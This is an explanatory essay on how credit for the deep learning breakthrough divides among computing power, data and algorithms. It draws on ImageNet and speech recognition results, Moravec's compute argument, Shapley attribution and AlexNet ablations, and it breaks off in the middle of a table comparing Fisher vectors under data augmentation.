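# How much of the deep learning breakthrough came from computing power, data and algorithms

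## The breakthrough and the dispute over its causes

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Between about 2010 and 2012 these networks overtook older methods, first in speech recognition and then in image recognition, and within a few years they had become the standard tool in both fields. People who write about the breakthrough mostly attribute it to more computing power, more data and better algorithms, but they disagree about how much each contributed. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, describes the three drivers as well known but their relative importance as "less obvious". Epoch AI's current overview, *AI scaling*, opens with the claim that scale dominates the story of AI progress, though "scale" there covers data and electric power as well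 as computing.

The relative contributions of computing power, data and algorithms matter for forecasting. Someone who credits the breakthrough mainly to cheaper computers can estimate when future advances will come by extrapolating the price of computing, but this method doesn't work for someone who credits new ideas.

### What changed between 2010 and 2012

Speech recognisers of the 2000s cut a recording into short slices and used an acoustic model to score how well each slice fitted the possible speech sounds. This model was usually a Gaussian mixture, which describes each sound as a weighted sum of bell curves, while a hidden Markov model dealt with timing. Researchers had first tried neural networks as acoustic models more than twenty years earlier, according to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), but Gaussian mixtures stayed standard. That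 changed after 2009, when deep networks did well on TIMIT, a small test of recognising individual speech sounds. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) pooled the experience of groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. They reported that three research groups had since tried deep networks on five tasks with much larger vocabularies, and that the networks beat well-tuned Gaussian systems on all five.

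The result that drew most attention came from Microsoft. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the word error rate on a benchmark of telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. Word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of words the system got wrong, $D$ the number it missed, $I$ the number it inserted, and $N$ the number of words actually spoken.

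In image recognition, the breakthrough came through a contest. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and her team released ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images that online workers had sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010, her group ran a yearly competition on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Every team trained on the same images and was tested on the same hidden set.

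The official account of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), defines the score. For each test image $i$ with true label $C_i$, a program submits five guesses $c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{i5}$. Let $d_{ij}$ be 0 if guess $j$ is right and 1 if it is wrong. The top-5 error over $N$ images is then

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d_{ij}$$

so an image counts as correct if any of the five guesses hits. Top-1 error counts only the program's most confident guess, and accuracy is 100% minus the error. The two can lie far apart. On the 2010 test images, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the reprint of their paper on the network now known as AlexNet, report a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0% for the same model.

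The winners in 2010 and 2011 computed image features that people had designed by hand and fed them to support vector machines, classifiers that look for the cleanest boundary between classes. Their top-5 errors were 28.2% and 25.8%. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep network in either year. In 2012 the only one was AlexNet, which had 60 million adjustable parameters and won with 16.4% against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The 15.3% that popular accounts often give for AlexNet belongs to an entry that the Toronto team trained on additional ImageNet pictures from outside the contest set, so 16.4% is the fair number to compare with the runner-up's. The entries differed in method, hardware and much else at once, so the gap of nearly ten points does not by itself show which difference was responsible. In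 2013 the vast majority of entrants used deep convolutional networks.

### What goes into a trained network

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number that depends on it. The weights, or parameters, start at random values. Training means showing the network an example, comparing its output with the right answer, and nudging every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The program finds that direction by working backwards from the last layer, a procedure called backpropagation that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised in 1986. It repeats this process for thousands or trillions of examples.

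Training has three inputs. The data are the examples, here images or recordings with correct labels. The algorithm covers how the layers connect, how much each training step adjusts the network, and which techniques help it train well. AlexNet, for example, used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot simply memorise its examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

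Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI's researchers estimate it. They either count the operations that the network's design implies or multiply the training time by the speed of the hardware. For the second method, they often had to assume that the chips ran at a tenth of their rated speed. Under that assumption, a chip rated at $10^{12}$ operations a second performs about $8.6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP in ten days. If the chip actually ran at three tenths of its rated speed, the estimate is too low by a factor of three. The estimates also cover only the final run, leaving out the failed and exploratory runs before it, which may have used far more compute.

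The inputs depend on one another. A network with many parameters fits accidental patterns in a small dataset. Hinton and colleagues point out that a very large training set reduces this problem but makes training require a great deal of compute. Neither more data nor more compute would have helped them much without the other.

Researchers mainly use two tools to separate the effects of compute, data and algorithms. In an ablation, they remove or revert one component, such as dropout, and measure how much worse the result gets. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that relates error to compute, data or network size. It often takes the form $E \approx a\,C^{-b}$, where $E$ is the error, $C$ is the compute, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $b$ were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the error by about a fifth.

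### Three meanings of "more compute"

The total number of operations can rise because chips get cheaper, because someone spends more money, or because engineers get better at making many chips work on one network at once. People who argue about compute often don't distinguish between these causes.

Before deep learning, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Epoch AI finds that it then doubled about every six months, and dates the change to 2010 rather than to AlexNet. Chips did not improve that fast, so the difference must come mostly from spending more money and running more chips together. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth for the most compute-intensive models to the number of chips and, in a separate analysis, about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs.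 Both figures describe the years of large industrial projects rather than 2012.

AlexNet ran on two Nvidia gaming cards, each with a graphics processing unit (GPU) containing hundreds of small processors that work in parallel. In 2006 Nvidia had released CUDA, a platform that let programmers use GPUs for things other than graphics. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* puts AlexNet's speed gain over an ordinary processor at hundreds of times. Hinton and colleagues, writing about speech recognition in the same year as AlexNet, put the gain lower, at between ten and a hundred times. Their main complaint was that neural networks were harder to spread over a large cluster of computers than Gaussian mixtures, the rival method, which the networks nevertheless outperformed in speech recognition. The computing power that mattered then came from cheap,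 fast individual chips, whose development the games market had funded.

### Moravec's argument

The compute-bottleneck thesis holds that AI progressed slowly before the 2010s mainly because computers were too weak. It predates the breakthrough, and its best-known version comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs improve at the rate that researchers get faster hardware. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), which he compared to an insect's brain.

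Moravec attributed the stall partly to money. Chips kept getting cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he wrote that the machines AI researchers used cost about $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the end of that decade. After 1990 there was little left to cut, so cheaper chips finally gave each program more computing power, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive on roads. "Seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting", he wrote. His forecast relied on chip prices alone. He estimated that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS, multiplied this by 100,000 to account for the size of the whole brain, and expected cheap machines to reach the resulting 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

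Moravec's evidence is a correlation in time, and much else changed in the 1990s, including the methods. He observed that programs running at 100 MIPS relied on learning, where programs at 1 MIPS had relied on careful hand-coding. His best support is computer chess, the one visible field whose sponsors kept providing the largest machines. It was also the one that improved steadily from the 1950s until Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Even there, he credits a handful of good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences searched. Chess also rewards brute search more directly than vision or speech does, so it is an imperfect guide to how AI would have progressed with better computers.

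In the commentaries that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published with the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, the field shouldn't give supercomputers to a few people and dismiss the rest. Moravec replied that confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the remaining 1% would multiply the power per site by about a hundred. That gain would be large, but a thousand times smaller than the growth in general computing that AI had missed. The exchange shows why chips and money need to be distinguished, since a field can be short of compute because nobody can build the machine or because nobody will pay for it.

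### Three versions of the thesis

"Compute was the bottleneck" can mean several things, and different evidence is relevant to each. $P(c, d, a)$ denotes the performance that researchers get from compute $c$, data $d$ and algorithms $a$. Subscript 0 refers to the early 1990s and subscript 1 to 2012.

- Computing power was sufficient: $P(c_1, d_0, a_0) \approx P(c_1, d_1, a_1)$. Researchers of the early 1990s, given the machines of 2012, would have come close to the results of 2012 with their own data and methods.
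- Computing power was necessary: $P(c_0, d_1, a_1)$ falls far short of $P(c_1, d_1, a_1)$. The same researchers, given ImageNet and the AlexNet recipe but left with their own machines, would have failed.
- Computing power was the constraint that bound last. At some date before 2012 the data and the algorithms were already good enough, and only the machines were missing.

The claim that computing power was sufficient for the breakthrough is the boldest and the easiest to refute, since one experiment with an old method on a modern machine can count heavily against it. The claim that it was necessary is much easier to believe, but it doesn't show that computing power deserves more credit than data or algorithms, which may each have been necessary too.

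The dates fit poorly with the claim that computing power was the last constraint to be lifted. CUDA, which provided a way to program GPUs, came out in 2006, ImageNet followed in 2009, and the contest's official account describes dropout as novel in 2012. However, GPUs kept getting faster every year, and dropout may not have been essential. Practitioners also disagreed about the missing piece. Looking back over two decades, Hinton and colleagues named hardware and learning algorithms, while *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* names computation and the amount of training data.

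All three versions could also understate the role of compute, because faster machines let researchers try more ideas, and some of what later looks like a better algorithm may have come from those extra experiments. Training compute counts only the final run, so it leaves them out.

### The jump and the later gains

The jump from the methods of 2011 to AlexNet and the improvement from AlexNet onwards are two separate things to explain. The table gives the winning top-5 errors, from the contest's official account up to 2013 and from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) after that. The last column is calculated from these errors.

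| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Cut in error since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% (two years) |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task. The 2012 drop is the largest in the table in percentage points, but proportionally it is smaller than the drops of 2014 and 2015. AlexNet reduced the error by a factor of 1.6, and the following five years reduced it by a further factor of about seven. 2012 stands out because progress the year before had been much smaller. The choice of scale also changed Sarah Constantin's conclusion in an early attempt at the question, published in 2017 on her blog, srconstantin. She first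 wrote that progress in image recognition was flattening out, then corrected herself because the improvement was roughly steady from 2010 to 2016 on a logarithmic scale of error, with a break in 2012. She found clear jumps in image and speech recognition and none in strategy games or language tasks, but could not tell whether the jumps were larger than the extra processing power would have produced anyway.

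Most published attempts to divide the credit measure only the gains after AlexNet. From AlexNet on, the ImageNet winners are all neural networks that researchers can rerun, and their training compute is known or easy to estimate, so researchers can measure how many fewer operations a 2015 network needs to match AlexNet. The step from 2011 to 2012 can't be measured this way because a support vector machine on hand-designed features and a convolutional network turn extra compute into accuracy at quite different rates. Nobody knows how far the older method would have gone with two GPUs and a few years of the same attention from researchers.

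Moravec's thesis, however, is about the decades before AlexNet. A finding that algorithms contributed half of the progress between 2012 and 2017, or a tenth of it, would not settle whether a shortage of computing power had held neural networks back in 1995. Answering that requires experiments that run older networks on newer machines, or newer methods with only the computing power available before 2012.

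## Why a share of credit depends on how it is calculated

Experiments that run old methods on new machines produce accuracies. Turning those accuracies into a share of credit takes a further step, and there is more than one defensible way to do it. Suppose researchers had an old and a new method, and an old and a new compute budget. They tried all four combinations on the same test images and got these top-1 accuracies:

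| | Old compute | New compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old method | 71% | 83% |
| New method | 90% | 95% |

The two changes together add 24 points, and the share due to compute depends on which change is made first. If the method changes first, accuracy rises from 71% to 90%, and the larger budget then adds the last 5 points, or 21% of the gain. If the budget changes first, accuracy rises from 71% to 83%, so compute is credited with 12 points, or 50%. The four accuracy figures don't favour either order, and neither does history, since budgets and methods grew side by side.

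The two answers differ because extra compute adds 12 points to the old method but only 5 to the new one. Ablations have the same problem. Reverting only the compute in the finished system loses 5 points and reverting only the method loses 12, which leaves 7 of the 24 points unassigned. Upgrading only the compute in the old system gains 12 points and upgrading only the method gains 19, which together are 7 more than the total.

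The share also depends on the unit. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains near the top look small. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes, but it counts for less than going from 71% to 83%, which removes about four in ten. Statisticians often convert such figures to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale with no ceiling. On this scale, 71%, 83%, 90% and 95% become 0.895, 1.586, 2.197 and 2.944. Compute then adds 0.69 of the total 2.05 if it changes first and 0.75 if it changes last, so its share is 34% or 36% and the order hardly matters. With the logarithm of the error rate, the shares are 30% and 39%. So the new method seems to make extra compute less useful when measured by accuracy and more useful when measured by the logarithm of the error rate, though the networks are the same.

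### Averaging over the orders

If no order is right, one can average over all of them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who win them together. The Shapley value of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ factors and $v(S)$ is the performance when the factors in $S$ have their new values and the rest keep their old ones. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ change before $i$. In the example, compute gets $(12+5)/2 = 8.5$ points, or 35%, and the method gets 15.5 points, or 65%.

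*A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only this decomposition combines. The contributions add up exactly to the whole. They don't depend on the order in which the factors are removed. A factor that never affects the outcome gets zero. The rule is also linear, so the contributions to a sum of two outcomes are the sums of the separate contributions. Changing the factors in a single order satisfies the first property but not the second. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with forecasting systems, describes such a "walk" as exact but not "order invariant".

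Shapley's rule avoids an arbitrary order by splitting joint effects equally. The larger budget alone adds 12 points and the new method alone adds 19, but together they add 7 fewer than the sum, so the rule deducts 3.5 points from each. The equal split is a convention that follows from requiring factors to be treated symmetrically, and no measurement could confirm or refute it.

The rule also needs a result for every combination of old and new factors. Compute, data and algorithms give eight combinations, and nobody has trained a network for most of them. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) filled in the missing results with a formula fitted to published ones. Their shares, which Epoch AI rounds to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data, therefore depend on what the formula predicts for networks that nobody built, such as one with a 2012 method and a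 2021 budget. They repeated the calculation in log-odds, and no share moved by more than two and a half points. This is only weak evidence that the choice of scale doesn't matter, because a Shapley share can stay the same while the shares it averages change. In the worked example, the Shapley share of compute is 35% on both scales, even though the two single orders give 21% and 50% on one scale and 34% and 36% on the other.

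### When every factor is necessary

If a new method and a new computing budget each achieve nothing alone but together produce the whole gain, whichever changes last gets 100% of the credit. The Shapley value gives each 50%. If data is a third necessary factor, each gets a third, and if an analyst then counts "algorithms" as two necessary inventions, the share of compute falls to a quarter. In this case, the shares depend only on how many factors the analyst chose to list.

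In epidemiology, the shares of disease attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, show this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 person-years, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the differences are causal, people who do both would have had 3 cases instead of 12 without smoking, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Without alcohol they would have had 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The sum exceeds 100% because some cases need both causes, and such sums have no upper limit. *The causal pie model*, which applies the same reasoning to biology, gives the example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source, for a total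 of "500% causality".

Another of their examples resembles the ImageNet contest. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks, but only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain shows it. A farmer who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn will think it comes from diet. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet. Likewise, every team in the contest trained on the same images, so the amount of data explains none of the differences between entries, even though the data was indispensable. If an experimenter trained AlexNet on image collections of different sizes, the amount of data would explain all of the differences in its results.

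The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general objection in his 1974 essay *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, reprinted as Lewontin (2006). If two men lay bricks, we can compare their work by counting the bricks each has laid. But when one man only prepares the mortar for the other's bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick doesn't show who contributed more to the wall. Lewontin was criticizing the use of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. He pointed out that a trait with a heritability of 1.0 in one population can still change completely after a simple change of environment. The share describes the conditions in which it was measured and does not predict what an intervention would do.

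It is usually better to ask what would have happened without one of the factors. In the worked example, accuracy would have been 90% with the new method and the old budget, so the larger budget was responsible for 5 points, assuming researchers would have found the new method anyway. The Shapley figure of 8.5 points doesn't correspond to any single experiment.

### Substitutes and complements

How much a missing factor would have cost depends on how well the others can stand in for it. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution:

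$$Y = \bigl(\gamma C^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)A^{\rho}\bigr)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\rho = 1$, $\sigma$ is infinite and the inputs are perfect substitutes, so enough of one can fully replace the other. When $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) uses the same function for human and machine labour.

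In the table, both inputs grow from 1 to 4 and $\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so output also grows from 1 to 4.

| Relation between the inputs | Output if only one input grows | Share of compute if it grows first | Share if it grows last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect substitutes ($\rho = 1$) | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Cobb-Douglas ($\rho \to 0$) | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Complements ($\rho = -1$) | 1.6 | 20% | 80% |
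| Fixed proportions ($\rho \to -\infty$) | 1 | 0% | 100% |

Compute's Shapley share is 50% in every row. But if compute had stayed constant, output would have reached 2.5 with perfect substitutes and would not have grown at all with fixed proportions. This difference is what matters for the compute-bottleneck thesis, and a Shapley share does not measure it.

Erdil and Besiroglu add the logarithm of training compute to a yearly trend for algorithms, which amounts to the Cobb-Douglas form. After a reader asked whether their data showed substitutes or complements, they replied that the model assumes the two can replace each other and that the data cannot test the assumption. The reason is mathematical. Near the usual mix of compute and algorithms, with units chosen so that $C = A$ there, the production function is approximately

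$$\ln Y \approx \gamma \ln C + (1-\gamma)\ln A + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\gamma(1-\gamma)(\ln C - \ln A)^2$$

The parameter $\rho$ appears only in the last term, which is tiny unless the mix of compute and algorithms is unusual. With equal weights, $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = -1$ give outputs that differ by only 0.2% when compute is 10% above its usual ratio to algorithms. At four times the usual ratio, the outputs are 2.5 and 1.6. Researchers mostly train networks with the methods and budgets of their year, so the published record contains few cases that would distinguish the two values of $\rho$.

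They expected compute, data and algorithms to be somewhat complementary at extreme ratios, and warned against using the model to predict how networks with an unusual combination of the three would perform. It therefore can't be used to judge whether the AlexNet recipe would have worked on the machines of the early 1990s. Running the missing experiments would help, but they thought the results would tend to exaggerate the need for compute, because techniques for large networks often do worse than older ones at small scale, and few people have a reason to tune them for small amounts of compute.

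The same uncertainty affects estimates for AI research as a whole. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers' labour and research compute, which makes them good substitutes. When compute is measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the estimate is −0.10, which is within the margin of error of zero, the value for perfect complements.

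### Other choices that move a share

Instead of accuracy points, many studies measure how much compute a newer method saves in reaching a fixed level of performance, and the result depends on the level chosen. An old network can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so the new method seems to add little, but the old network may need an enormous amount to reach a hard target. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to reach 60% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet every 7.7 months. The halving time was 6.7 months for 80% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%. The estimates are fairly similar for moderate targets, and most of the elevenfold range comes from the last step, close to the best accuracy that networks had then reached without additional training data.

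Language models show a similar effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The choice of baseline can change the answer even more. If a new method's advantage grows with scale, measuring against the old method will show algorithmic progress whenever budgets grow, even in years when nobody invents anything, while measuring against the new method will show none. A badly tuned baseline also inflates the credit given to later methods. Gundlach and colleagues improved their LSTM materially just by turning off dropout, which helps little when training on a very large amount of web text.

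Converting an accuracy gain into compute saved can change its apparent size by orders of magnitude. Under the scaling law $E \approx aC^{-b}$, where $E$ is error and $C$ is compute, a method that halves the error matches the gain from multiplying compute by $2^{1/b}$, which is about 1,000 if $b = 0.1$ and about 10 if $b = 0.3$. The four accuracies in the worked example are not enough for this conversion, which also requires knowing how much compute the old method would need to reach 90% or 95%, and perhaps no amount would be enough.

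Where the conversion is possible, shares are easiest to calculate in orders of magnitude, because the factors multiply and their logarithms add up in any order. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given performance fell between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues put the total saving implied by that work at about 22,000-fold, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, while training compute grew by seven. Algorithms would then account for 4.3 of 11.3 orders of magnitude, or 38%, assuming the saving is the same at every scale.

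The share also depends on whether researchers measure algorithmic progress directly or infer it from what compute and data don't explain. Ho and colleagues, like Erdil and Besiroglu, fit a scaling law that represents algorithmic progress as a trend over calendar years. Anything that improved results from year to year without adding compute or data then counts as algorithmic progress, including better-chosen data and more careful tuning. If the compute estimates for older networks are too low, that error also affects the estimate of algorithmic progress.

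The alternative is to test each improvement separately, but the results then have to be combined. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the individual gains they measured and got a factor of 21.7, but a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as their LSTM. Even after adding improvements measured by others, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain from the fitted trend. They attribute most of the gap to improvements whose advantage grows with scale.

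## Direct comparisons in image recognition, 2012 to 2014

Since all the teams in the 2012 ImageNet contest trained on the same images, the amount of data can't explain why AlexNet won, though it may have been a precondition. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that ImageNet held enough labelled examples to train a large convolutional network without severe overfitting. They noted that labelled image collections had until recently contained only tens of thousands of pictures. The entries differed in method, hardware and the details of training, and other groups' experiments on the older methods help to separate the effects of these differences.

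### The entries of 2012

ImageNet's results for that year list six teams in the classification task. The University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, and the other five all built on Fisher vectors, the leading image representation of the time. To compute one, a program samples thousands of small patches from a picture and describes each with a short list of hand-designed numbers, such as the directions of the edges in it. A Gaussian mixture, fitted in advance to patches from many pictures, models what patches usually look like. The Fisher vector records how the patches of one picture deviate from that model. For Gaussian $k$, with weight $w_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, one part of it is

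$$G_{\mu,k} = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_k}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t(k)\,\frac{x_t - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $x_t$ is the description of patch $t$, $T$ is the number of patches, and $\gamma_t(k)$ is the probability that the patch belongs to Gaussian $k$. A similar term records the spread. With $K$ Gaussians, $D$ numbers per patch and $R$ regions of the picture, the vector has $2DKR$ entries. A linear support vector machine for each category then learns one weight per entry, and these weights are the only part of the system that comes from labelled images.

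The runner-up had a top-5 error of 26.2%, Oxford 27.0%, a joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA 27.1%, and Amsterdam 29.6%. The first three used different features and classifiers but finished within a point of each other, about ten points behind AlexNet, which reached 16.4% by averaging five networks. A single network had an error of 18.2%, so averaging accounts for only a small part of the lead, and the runner-up had also combined several classifiers. According to ImageNet's analysis of the contest, AlexNet did better than the runner-up in nearly all categories.

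The older systems also had many adjustable weights. The Xerox and INRIA entry used vectors with about a million entries, which for 1,000 categories means about a billion weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. But those weights could only combine features that people had already chosen, whereas AlexNet also learned its features from the labelled images.

### What the AlexNet ablations explain

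AlexNet has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters called kernels across the picture, and the last three connect every unit to every unit of the layer before. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it for about 90 passes through the images, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card had only 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half of the kernels on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

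They reported how much several components contributed. Except where noted, the table shows how many points the error rises without each one, mostly on the 2010 contest images. The top-5 figure for colour shifts comes from a Berkeley team that rebuilt AlexNet for the 2013 contest without this one step and attributed its one-point shortfall to the omission.

| Component | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
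| --- | --- | --- |
| Full width on two cards, against half as many kernels on one | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalisation (damping a unit when its neighbours are active) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling (summarising overlapping patches of units) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| One of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |
| Random colour shifts in the training images | over 1 | about 1 |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
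| Averaging five networks (2012 images) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Rectified linear units | not given | not given |
| Dropout | not given | not given |
| Random crops and mirror images in training | not given | not given |

The first six top-1 figures add up to about 8 points, close to AlexNet's 8.2-point lead over the best published Fisher vector result on the same images (a top-1 error of 37.5% against 45.7%). The match is a coincidence and does not show that the six components explain the whole lead. Krizhevsky and colleagues removed the components one at a time, and losses measured that way need not add up. Even if they did, that would only mean that a convolutional network without these refinements performs about as well as Fisher vectors. It would not explain why such a network, which learns its features from raw pixels, could match features designed by hand over a decade.

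The last three rows have no error figures, although the text suggests that they mattered most. Krizhevsky and colleagues judged rectified linear units to be the most important new feature of the architecture. These units output $\max(0, x)$. Earlier networks used functions like $\tanh(x)$, which flatten out for large inputs and make learning slow there. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached 25% training error six times faster than one with tanh units. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, training it with tanh units would have taken about a month instead of under a week. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they couldn't have experimented with networks this large using the older units. Rectified units are an algorithmic change, but they shortened training much as a faster graphics card would have.

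Dropout, by contrast, roughly doubles the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially. Random crops and mirror images enlarge the training set by a nominal factor of 2,048, though the copies are highly dependent on one another. Without them, Krizhevsky and colleagues would have had to use much smaller networks. One algorithmic change therefore made a large network practical to train, and two others limited its overfitting on 1.2 million images. Their share of the ten-point lead is unknown because nobody reported AlexNet's ImageNet error without them.

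### How Fisher vectors responded to more data and compute

The older method also improved when researchers gave it more resources. In *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Sánchez and Perronnin raised the number of Gaussians from 16 to 256, which lengthened the vector from 2,048 to 32,768 entries. Top-5 accuracy rose from 32.7% to 46.2% on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, but only from 97.5% to 98.2% on ten categories.

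For Fisher vectors too, more data helped mainly when the model was large, which made the vectors long. Sánchez and Perronnin also trained on Flickr photographs in 18 categories and scored the results by average precision, which rewards a classifier for ranking the right pictures first. Going from 45,000 to 926,000 images added 0.6 points with 16 Gaussians in the model and 5.3 points with 256. A contest with only a few thousand training images would therefore have hidden most of the benefit of larger models.

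Their best system for the 2010 contest images sampled ten times as many patches per picture, used vectors of about 524,000 entries, and added a second set of features for colour. Its error of 25.7% is the Fisher vector result that AlexNet beat. Each of the two feature types took about 3.5 days on one machine with 16 processors. The whole system therefore took about a week, similar to a single AlexNet, though the graphics cards would have performed many more operations in that time.

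Memory was as much of an obstacle as arithmetic. Sánchez and Perronnin calculated that the uncompressed vectors for the whole 2010 contest dataset would fill about 2.8 terabytes. When they tried to train on uncompressed vectors half that length, reading the data took so long that on average they could use only one of the 16 processors. Compressing the vectors by a factor of up to 64 let them use all 16. The compressed training set still took up 20 GB, far more than the 3 GB on one of AlexNet's cards. Faster processors alone would have helped this pipeline little. Once the vectors fitted in memory, about ten times as many training steps added only one or two points.

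Lengthening the vectors further brought smaller gains, but published results differ on how much smaller. In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013) reached about 64% top-5 accuracy on the 2010 images with 4,000 entries and 73.1% with 64,000. They cite 74.5% for a million entries, a gain of 1.4 points for sixteen times the length. But in the 2012 contest, the Xerox and INRIA team submitted both sizes, and the longer vectors cut its error from 33.4% to 27.1%. The systems also differed in how they combined edge and colour features, so neither comparison isolates the effect of length.

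New ideas had helped the older method more than this. In *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large Scale Image Classification*, Perronnin, Sanchez and Mensink (2010) made several changes to the original Fisher kernel method and raised average precision from 47.9% to 58.3% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of about 10,000 photographs in 20 categories.

One comparison of the two methods used a much larger collection, a version of ImageNet with 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, with one extra layer, on half of these images. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best published result. The 20-point lead is more than twice the 8.7-point lead on the 2010 contest images, but in both cases the network removed about a third of the errors. This gives little reason to think that extra images helped the network more than the other method,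 at least at that scale. The larger collection also has about ten times as many categories, which makes the task harder for both methods.

### The same augmentation and the same classifier

The contest left open whether Fisher vectors would have done better with the training techniques used for the network. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, whose Oxford group had entered a Fisher vector system in 2012, tested this in *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014). They suspected that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each picture, might explain part of the gap, because researchers had mostly applied it to networks. So they gave both methods the same ten copies of each image, made from five crops and their mirror images, and trained the same kind of linear support vector machine on the resulting features. They compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2007, using mean average precision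 over its 20 categories.

| | No augmentation | With augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher vectors (512 Gaussians) | 65.4 | 68.0 |
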